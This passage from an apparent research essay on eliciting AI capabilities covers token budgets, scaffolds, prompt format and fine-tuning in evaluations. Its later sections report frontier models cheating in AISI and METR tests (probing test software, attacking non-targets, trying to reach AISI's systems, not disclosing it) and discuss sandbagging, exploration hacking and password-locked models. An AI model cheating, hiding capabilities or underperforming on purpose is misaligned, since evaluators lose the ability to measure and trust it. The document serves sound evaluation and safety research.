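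Part of a score can also come from the scaffold. In an extreme case, the scaffold might contain a finished hacking program and need the model only to type "go", so any model would score 100%. Anwar and colleagues suggest dividing the credit with methods from game theory, such as the Shapley value, which averages what each part contributes over every order in which the parts could be added. Suppose the scaffold alone succeeds 10% of the time, the model alone 20%, and the two together 80%. The model adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 70 if it is added to the scaffold, so its share is 45. The 70 is more useful for judging risk, because it measures how much the model helps an attacker who already has the scaffold.

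Another way to separate the parts is to do some of the work for the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares a model's performance on one step of a task when it works unaided, when it is given correct results for the earlier steps, and when it is given false ones. Similarly, in Cooling Tower, where Mythos Preview never reached the industrial equipment, starting it past the office network would have directly tested its skill with that equipment.

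A capability can also depend on access to a manual. Anwar and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini 1.5 learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from teaching materials in its prompt. The model therefore had this capability only for people who had those materials. A manual available in every public library belongs in nearly everyone's *E*(*b*).

Elicitation can include a manual but not an answer key. Otherwise, the best elicitation for any exam would be a prompt containing the answers. Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it isn't evidence that the model can add. They propose changing the numbers to see whether the answer changes, then rewording the question to see whether the answer stays the same. The Kalamang translator would pass this kind of test,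 since it would give a new translation for a new sentence. The maximum in the formula should be taken only over elicitation that passes the test.

### Propensity, products and users

Propensity is how readily a model does something in ordinary use. A model trained to refuse may almost never help with hacking and still be very good at it. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human ratings, the usual way to produce refusals, mostly changes whether a model tries and doesn't affect how well it does when it tries. They note that slight further fine-tuning easily undoes the refusals. Other models freely give dangerous chemistry advice but get the chemistry wrong. Measuring propensity means counting how often a behavior occurs under typical conditions, so an average is appropriate.

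If a company puts a perfect content filter around a model that can write malware, the product can't produce malware but the model inside still can. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) identifies two natural candidates for the thing that has a capability, the bare model and the whole deployed system with its tools and fixed instructions. If it is the bare model, a prompt or a scaffold is just further input and fine-tuning creates a different model. *C*(*M*, *b*) starts from the bare model but allows fine-tuning as a method, because people who hold the weights can do it.

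A product can be weaker or stronger than the model inside it. A filter restricts what users can do, but built-in web search and a well-made scaffold may let a beginner do far more than the raw weights would. The filter protects the public only while the weights stay secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without it.

A person using a model may be able to do things that the model can't do alone. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create it by itself. The person may fix the model's mistakes or notice which of its suggestions works. Testing the model alone would miss this.

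### Capability for whom?

On one view, the only capabilities that matter for misuse are those a stated actor can elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators who worry about misuse need to consider only what humans can elicit. Attackers could not use an ability that none of them could draw out. A rule could then specify the attacker, perhaps an amateur with a chat window or a government with stolen weights, and *b* would follow from the description. This helps evaluators by giving them a definite quantity to look for.

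Specifying *b* is still hard. Barnett and Thiergart note that the capabilities of the most sophisticated states are classified, so evaluators have to guess. If the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers have much the same access to the model as the evaluators. Motive also matters, because a state with its own experts may not bother to elicit a model that can do no more than they can, but it may invest heavily if the model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper.

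This view is harder to defend when the model itself is the source of the risk. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, might use abilities that no human evaluator has drawn out. Fine-tuning may not reveal these abilities, because evaluators can't train a model on examples they don't have. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a type of security flaw that humans have never discovered. The model might also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test.

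The formula still makes sense if we treat the model as another actor. The model has a limited number of tokens, a limited set of tools and limited time before somebody notices what it is doing, which together give a value of *b*. But *E*(*b*) then has to include every strategy the model could come up with by itself. Professional hackers can reasonably stand in for amateur criminals because they know most of what the amateurs know, but nobody can stand in for the model with the same confidence.

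## How far results move with budget, scaffold, prompt and fine-tuning

The measured effects of elicitation, on which premise 2 says results depend, range from nothing detectable to more than sixty percentage points. Their size varies with the task, the model and what the evaluator changes. If better elicitation usually added only half a percentage point, evaluators could account for it by adding a small allowance to every score.

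### Budget

AISI gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and recorded how their scores changed on five benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Three of the models came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. TerminalBench has tasks that the model does by typing commands into a computer, and SWE-Bench Pro has tasks that require changes to real software projects. FrontierMath has expert-level mathematics problems, Humanity's Last Exam has hard questions from many academic fields, and HealthBench has medical conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. The study also reuses AISI's data on capture-the-flag challenges and The Last Ones, bringing the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

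In the main experiment, every model used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Each attempt had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the record of an attempt grew past 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part and continued from the summary. It could also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another, up to 999 times, unless a second model judged that it was repeating itself. Each model made ten attempts at every task, five without feedback and five in which it was told after each submission whether its answer was right.

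One long attempt also gives a result for every smaller budget. If a model first reaches the right answer after 3 million tokens, the attempt counts as a failure at any budget below that and a success at any budget above it. Averaging over attempts gives the success rate at each budget, which is the capability curve. The method assumes that a model with a tighter limit would have worked the same way until it ran out of tokens, which may be wrong if the model is told its limit and shortens its work to fit.

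McFadyen and colleagues then compared scores at each benchmark's usual published budget with scores at their own caps.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
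| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, the budget rose 78-fold, which is about 1.9 tenfold increases. TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, but the cap there was only 37% above the usual budget. Per tenfold increase, they rose almost as fast as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench scores were close to flat. These figures are rough. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, so each problem counts for more than eight points, and the gains on it varied between models by about as much as the average gain.

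AISI's blog post on the same work reports gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks, far more than the 1.3 and 0.3 points in the table, because it starts from a smaller token budget. The blog post measures the gain from 1 million tokens to 10 million. McFadyen and colleagues measured gains from the largest budget used in published tests of each benchmark. They had to convert time limits and turn limits into tokens, and found that published budgets run from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from about 0.5 million to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The blog post's figure therefore includes any gain on TerminalBench between 1 million and 7.3 million tokens, which theirs leaves out. An evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens misses a lot on these software tasks, but allowing 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro captures almost everything.

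A score that has stopped rising with more tokens can still rise if the tokens are used differently. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the full budget among ten separate attempts instead of one long one, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%, and on the other three benchmarks by 3 to 6 points. A user benefits from this only if they can recognise the best of the ten answers. The models couldn't be relied on to choose it, since on HealthBench they sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one.

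Feedback also changes the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when it was told whether each one was right and 9 points when it wasn't. On FrontierMath, feedback made a difference of only about 2 points. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where something outside the model can check the answer, as when a program either runs or crashes, but less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

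### Long tasks under a token limit

Budget has a large effect on results in hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from AISI, reports tests that AISI and Irregular each ran on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

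Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. The sums are still modest for a government institute. An attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost about $3,550 per model. AISI warns that its samples were too small to give precise success rates, and that it couldn't measure how much of the effect came from the scaffold rather than the model.

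For the cyber range, McFadyen and colleagues draw on a scaling study by Folkerts and colleagues at AISI and Irregular, along with AISI's later tests. Five models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones. Three were still completing more of its 32 steps near the limit. The other two had levelled off, which can happen because a model is stuck or because it has little left to do. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off at a low score, and a later version of Mythos Preview did so with most of the steps done.

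A token limit lowers results most on long tasks because, by AISI's estimates, they need the most tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 capture-the-flag tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to solve it. Individual tasks varied a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

The same problem affects estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes four times out of five. On its hacking tasks, AISI estimated that the best current models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. A minister who saw only the lower figure would underestimate the length of task these models can reliably handle by a factor of about seven.

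Extra tokens don't always help. METR (2026) raised the limit for Claude Opus 4.5 on its software tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. AISI suggests that a larger budget helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. This explains the contrast between hacking and HealthBench, but not METR's result, since a model can run code on software tasks too. Perhaps 8 million tokens were already enough for whatever Opus 4.5 could do on those tasks.

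### Scaffolds

The most dramatic example of a scaffold effect is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, on a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. Barnett and Thiergart recount that Project Naptime, a Google effort, then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

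*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites another large gap, which Pimpale and colleagues reported in 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software, with low elicitation effort and 62.2% with high effort.

Starace's own experiment tried to isolate the effect of the scaffold. It used GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models attempted 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones, three times each, in three scaffolds. One was ReAct, and another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that could ask for revisions. In the third, the model had to write a plan before it could use any tools, then carried it out.

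On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. These figures leave out attempts that failed because Anthropic's system returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read. The fault mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. In the study's primary analysis, which counts the faulty attempts as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Starace treats 28 as the corrected figure, but if harder questions triggered the fault more often, leaving out the failed attempts would inflate the planning scaffolds' scores.

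The largest gap in the primary analysis was 23 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier questions, where this small model did much worse when it wrote a plan first. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gaps were only 4 and 6 points. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, so the scores don't show any of them at its best.

ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus may therefore have improved because of better tools rather than planning. It did about equally well in both planning scaffolds, so the data don't show which. Haiku's score on the easier questions differed sharply between the planning scaffolds, and tools can't explain that difference because both had the same ones. The uncertainty about Opus barely weakens premise 2, because choosing the tools is part of elicitation.

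On hard coding tasks, by contrast, changing the scaffold may alter results no more than repeating the test does. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, three scaffolds that programmers already use. They then reran the same combinations of model and scaffold. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did repeating the test. Changing the model changed 26%. No scaffold was best for all the models. On a larger set of 447 tasks, the average scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line.

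Liu and Han did find a few large effects. Qwen3.8-27B, a Chinese model, scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue when a length limit cut off its reply. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but on the larger set the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

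These findings are consistent if scores differ greatly between a poor scaffold and a competent one, but little between competent ones. Project Naptime improved on a weak starting point, and Pimpale and colleagues compared low effort with high effort, whereas Liu and Han compared three finished products. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19% when researchers connected it to the benchmark with a minimal adapter and 73% with a full one. An evaluator who tried only the minimal adapter would have blamed the model for a fault in the connection.

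Two scaffolds can also reach similar scores while using very different numbers of tokens. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models on 50 command-line tasks in OpenCode, Goose and OpenHands. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, and most of the differences could have been chance. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, though some of that gap may come from different ways of counting tokens. If the counts are comparable, an average attempt used more than half a million tokens in OpenCode and roughly 13,000 in Goose. A limit of 100,000 tokens per attempt would then hardly affect Goose but would cut off many OpenCode attempts. The same model could then get very different scores in the two scaffolds, even though its scores are similar when the limit is high.

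Some scaffolds do much of a task in place of the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, which had to answer questions about what characters in a story know, want or believe about each other. Each builder could practise on a sample equal to 5% of the questions before the final test. The best scaffold raised the weaker model's average score from 49% to 91%, mostly by moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code and forcing answers into the right format.

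Much of that gain comes from the strong model's skill, stored in the scaffold's code like the finished hacking tool in the earlier example. Someone who obtained the scaffold could still use it with GPT-5.4-mini, so 91% is a fair measure of what the two can do together, though a poor one of what GPT-5.4-mini contributes.

### The wording and format of a question

Small changes to a prompt can also change results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) cites earlier work in which reordering the options in multiple-choice tests moved accuracy by 13% to 75%. Gringras compared the effects of question format and scaffolds, and the main scaffold study used 60,112 evaluations of six models. The tests measured bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

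The ReAct scaffold and a scaffold with several cooperating agents each lowered the average safety score by less than a point. A third scaffold, which split each question into parts and gave them to separate workers, lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold usually left out the answer choices, so the workers saw an open-ended question instead of a multiple-choice one.

Gringras then tested format on its own. Removing the answer options from otherwise identical questions raised scores by about 5 points on the bias test and 20 on the sycophancy test, and lowered them by 9 on a test of general knowledge. With the format fixed, a scaffold that gave three workers the whole question made almost no difference. Models gave good answers to 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice questions with or without the scaffold, and to 837 open-ended questions with it and 843 without. Some of the format effect may come from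 the marking, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones.

These results suggest that changing the scaffold doesn't always change the score. But the averages don't show the large effects on particular models. On the sycophancy test, the scaffold that broke up questions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 17 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 19. Also, safety scores mostly measure propensity, so they can't show that scaffolds leave capabilities unchanged. Starace's results on GAIA are more relevant to capabilities, and some of the effects there were large.

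### Fine-tuning

Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, and in theory this can make a very rare success routine, as Li and Liu's arithmetic showed. In August 2025 OpenAI tried to find out how far an attacker could get this way with gpt-oss, two models whose weights it was about to publish. In its study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. It trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it on biology tasks with a web browser and on capture-the-flag challenges in a coding environment. It compared the result with other open-weight models and with its own o3.

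OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, which it had rated below its "High" threshold in both biology and cybersecurity. It also found that the model might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The conclusion assumes that OpenAI trained the model about as well as a capable attacker would. That is reasonable for most attackers, since few have a frontier developer's staff, data and computers. But outside evaluators with only black-box access can't run a test like this.

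Fine-tuning can also change how much the scaffold matters. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on records of work in one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower when researchers moved them to another. The original models' scores varied much less between scaffolds. An evaluator who puts a fine-tuned model into the institute's standard scaffold could get a low score only because the model was fine-tuned for a different one.

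### Whether the gap shrinks as models improve

In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart suggested that future models might rely less on scaffolds and special tools, though they called this very uncertain. Evidence since then mostly supports this for coding tasks. METR compared its general-purpose scaffolds with the products Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in plain ReAct. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible next steps and has the model rate them.

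METR then resampled the results many times to compare the scaffolds. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial products, which are designed for a person to check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. METR thinks better prompts could have improved the results moderately.

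GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both date from 2025, and METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities have improved quickly since then. But Liu and Han found much the same with newer models. Of the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. With Opus 5, removing Claude Code's file-editing tools, removing its command line and using a version of the software from a year earlier each changed the score by at most one task.

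This stability may be partly due to the tasks becoming too easy. Opus 5.5 passed more than 90% of the tasks in the larger set, which left little room for a better scaffold to help. Starace's results are consistent with this. Excluding faulty attempts, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on GAIA's easier questions was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, Anthropic's strongest model in the study. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The scaffold may stop mattering once tasks are easy for a model, then matter again on harder ones. But Starace compared stronger and weaker models of about the same age, so the study can't show how the scaffold's effect changes from one generation to the next.

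The gap between results at small and large budgets appears to be growing. McFadyen and colleagues found that the two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while later models generally kept improving as the budget increased. However, newer models gained less from separate short attempts on all five of the main benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long attempt using the same total number of tokens. Limiting the length of each attempt can therefore conceal more of a model's capability than it used to, although limiting the number of attempts now conceals less.

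AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the time horizon on its hacking tasks has grown about 60% faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with one of 2.5 million, so each doubling takes about five-eighths as long. If that continues, an evaluator who keeps using the smaller limit will underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

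## What a success and a failure each show

Mythos Preview's three successes on The Last Ones proved that it could take over that network. Its seven failures proved much less, since a better scaffold or a larger budget might have turned them into successes. Premise 4 depends on this asymmetry but ignores luck and cheating, which evaluators must account for when they report a real score.

### How a result can be too high

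By definition, a model's expected score under any elicitation within a stated effort can't exceed its capability at that effort. But evaluators observe only the score from a few runs, marked by an imperfect grader, and that score can be higher than the capability.

One cause is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test's answers during training. If 20 of a test's 100 tasks have leaked, a model that solves all 20 and half of the other 80 scores 60%, but it would score 50% on fresh tasks. In February 2026 OpenAI gave contamination as one reason why SWE-bench Verified no longer measured progress at the frontier (Baker 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*). McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems. A memorised answer can still be dangerous, because a model that has memorised an attack on one version of a program can help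 a criminal whose target runs that version. Its score overstates only what it could do to unfamiliar software.

A model may also reach the goal by a route that the evaluator meant to rule out. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. AISI used a language model to search the records of its hacking tests for such actions. Every model in the analysis had tried to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the internet for solutions, while others attacked machines that weren't targets or probed the testing software for the answer. In one task that a configuration error had made impossible, the model ran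 code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and as far as they know, no successful cheating remains in the published figures. They can't rely on the models to disclose it. Models often didn't mention the cheating in their written reasoning, and when AISI asked about it, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

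One of METR's measurements depended heavily on how it scored cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time) of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

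METR's usual rule is the right one for a lower bound because a model gets no credit for work it didn't do, as long as METR catches the cheating. The rule may be too harsh, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Even so, the confidence interval around 11.3 hours starts at 5 hours, so a cautious reader would use 5.

Graders make mistakes in both directions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes coding tests that are too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than any valid solution. Strict tests make a result too low, so it is still a lower bound on what the model can do. That may not hold when tests are lenient, because they can make a result too high. NIST warns that models able to run code have many new ways to exploit a weak scoring function.

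Suppose a grader accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent. A model with no ability at the task would score 5% with one attempt and 92% with fifty, the same as a model that really succeeds 5% of the time. Repeated attempts help to reveal real capabilities, but they can also make a model appear to have one it lacks. McFadyen and colleagues used a language model to grade HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and checked that the grader's unreliability didn't explain the gains from separate attempts.

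Some scores are genuine but depend on help that no real user would have. For example, feedback on each answer raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The scoring was lenient even without feedback, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks.

Luck matters most when there are few runs. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, the evaluator knows that success is possible, but can be 95% confident only that the success rate is above about 0.5%. When McFadyen and colleagues compared generations of models, they counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of five attempts. A model that solves a task 5% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 2% chance of succeeding two or more times.

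Choosing the best of several methods introduces another bias. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on 20 tasks each, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every scaffold. By chance alone, the highest of the ten scores will average about 67%. The error grows with the number of scaffolds tried, but rerunning the top-scoring scaffold on fresh tasks avoids it.

Finally, a model can pass a test without doing the job the test stands for. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines AI-written changes to three open-source software projects. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 of these changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. About nine in ten had passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written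 changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, and METR divided the models' approval rates by that figure to correct for the inconsistency. Even then, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt each and no comments from a reviewer, and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, while others were merely untidy. An attacker wouldn't care about untidy code, so a score can overstate a model's usefulness to an employer without overstating the danger. A high score in a test of attack skills shows danger only if what passes the test would also work in a real attack.

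Evaluators can look for most of these errors after the test. If a success was false, they can read the transcript, check the answer or repeat the run. But if the elicitation missed a capability altogether, the records may contain no sign of it.

### What a failure shows

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities, partly because better elicitation might reveal more. They also point out that models can learn from material in their prompts. A model might lack only one of the skills that an attack requires. If it can learn that skill during the attack, tests of the separate skills will have made it look safer than it is. Even a model that narrowly fails all those tests could reach the required level this way. Evaluators may also fail to test for a danger because nobody has thought of it.

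Barnett and Thiergart are right that failed searches, however many, cannot logically prove that a capability is absent. They also hold that a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence of absence. How strong the evidence is depends on how good the search was.

Imagine 100 models, of which 50 have a dangerous capability. An evaluator searches each one with a detection probability of 0.5, and so finds the capability in 25 models and misses it in 25. Of the 75 models in which the search found nothing, 25 have the capability, or 33%. With a detection probability of 0.9, the evaluator misses only 5, and 5 of the remaining 55 models is 9%. In general, if *p* is the probability that the capability is there before the search and *d* is the detection probability, the probability after a failed search is

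*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

This assumes the search never reports a capability that isn't there. The starting probability matters as much as the search. If *p* is 0.9, because the model does very well on everything related, a failed search with *d* = 0.9 still leaves a 47% chance that the capability is there. If *p* is 0.1, a failed search with *d* of only 0.5 lowers the chance to 5%.

Repeating the search helps if the searches are independent. Starting from even odds, a second failure with *d* = 0.5 lowers the chance that the model has the capability from 33% to 20%. But a second team that uses the same scaffolds and has the same ideas will mostly miss the same things, so its failure adds little evidence.

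The IAEA can calculate *d* from the number of containers it checks. Evaluators can't do the same, because they have no list of all possible elicitation methods to sample from. But they can compare themselves with the attackers they worry about, or test their methods on models with a deliberately hidden capability.

### Bounding what a weaker actor can do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, takes almost the opposite position to Barnett and Thiergart. It defines elicitation as a procedure that sets an upper bound on what a model might achieve in a particular deployment. Suppose a developer hires 100 full-time contractors as a red team, to play the part of attackers. The contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists they stand in for, and are probably more skilled. If they can't get the model to do something dangerous,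 the terrorists probably can't either. To judge this, a regulator has to compare labour and skills, which is much easier than knowing everything a model could do.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this argument in principle for misuse by humans, provided that the evaluators outperform the attackers. They didn't believe evaluations met this condition in 2024.

The bound also becomes outdated as elicitation improves, so Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation from time to time. That helps only while the developer controls the weights and can react. Once the weights are public, the red team would have to match the work of every researcher who might improve the model over the following years, and Redwood Research doubts that any team could.

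Having more resources than the attackers isn't sufficient either. If the attackers have effort *a* and the red team has effort *b*, which is greater in every respect, then *C*(*M*, *a*) ≤ *C*(*M*, *b*). But the red team's result can be anywhere at or below *C*(*M*, *b*), including below *C*(*M*, *a*). The result is an upper bound on what the attackers can do only if the red team has found a method at least as good as their best one. Attackers may also benefit from being numerous. If a red team has a 50% chance of finding a particular trick, and each of 1,000 attackers working independently has a 0.1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one attacker finds it.

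### Training the model on the test

Evaluators with access to the weights can fine-tune a model on examples of the task before testing it on similar ones. If the model was failing because of an odd prompt, a habit of refusing or an attempt to look harmless, it should do just as badly on the training examples. Training penalises bad answers, so it should remove the cause of the failures. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has argued that this makes fine-tuning much more trustworthy than prompting for measuring capabilities. He thinks the main way it could fail is gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately interferes with how training changes it. A model would probably need a very detailed understanding of its own workings to do that.

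Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures. Good examples are expensive, so an evaluator may not have enough of them. Human examples may also teach a model to work in a way that doesn't suit it. In one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the humans might have made them perform worse.

When there are few tasks, training can also miss the one on which a model holds back. An evaluator with ten dangerous tasks might use five for training and five for testing. If the model has a reason to hold back on just one task, and that task is in the test set, the training does not address it.

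Some tasks have no examples to copy, as in Barnett and Thiergart's case of a type of security flaw that humans have never discovered. The evaluator can still check whether a break-in worked and reward the model if it did. *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* takes the optimistic view that if a model isn't wildly superhuman and can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can almost always get the model to do it. In the post's example, only a successful hacker could make a computer display a blue banana, so an evaluator who doesn't know how to hack the computer can check for success by watching the screen.

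This weakens Barnett and Thiergart's objection but doesn't remove it, because a model has to succeed occasionally during training before there is anything to reward. The model might never try the right approach because it is unlikely to think of it. It might also avoid that approach on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. Redwood Research suggests that people could propose approaches and check that the model really tries them, but this works only for approaches that people can think of. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation a messy empirical question, so the natural next step is an experiment.

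### Planting a capability and looking for it

To estimate a detection probability, researchers need models with hidden capabilities that they already know about. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the password to measure what each model could do, then tried to recover that performance by fine-tuning without the password. Such models are the closest thing evaluators have to the certified standard a laboratory uses to check its scales.

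The models were small even for 2024. When a task required a long answer, such as a computer program, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Examples written by a weaker model recovered less, no matter how many the researchers used. On one task, explaining mistakes in code, even good examples didn't bring the models up to the level they reached with the password.

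Greenblatt and colleagues also tried rewarding correct answers without showing the model any examples. This worked well for programming but much less well for mathematics. The locked model was imitating a model that was very weak at mathematics, so it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The optimistic hypothesis about checkable tasks therefore did well only where the model sometimes succeeded by itself.

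Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. This suggests that an evaluator doesn't always need examples of the exact task. But when Greenblatt and colleagues trained only on subjects they had never locked, they recovered little.

In those experiments the researchers knew what they were looking for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test. One team prepared five models, training two of them to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify them. The second team judged one of the five models correctly when it used mainly transcripts and changes of prompt, and two when it was allowed to fine-tune the models.

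But fine-tuning worked on both planted cases. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored full performance on that test. The second team caught one underperforming model this way, but ran out of time before trying the method on the test where the other model was underperforming. So the chance of detection depends on the team and its deadline as well as the method.

Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models without concealed capabilities, so it was an unreliable way to tell which models were underperforming. That unreliability matters much less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the improvement brings the result closer to the model's capability in either case.

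A team that recovers two planted capabilities out of two can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the detection probability is at least 22%. To show that it is at least 90%, the team would have to recover 29 out of 29 independent planted capabilities. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to estimate a rate.

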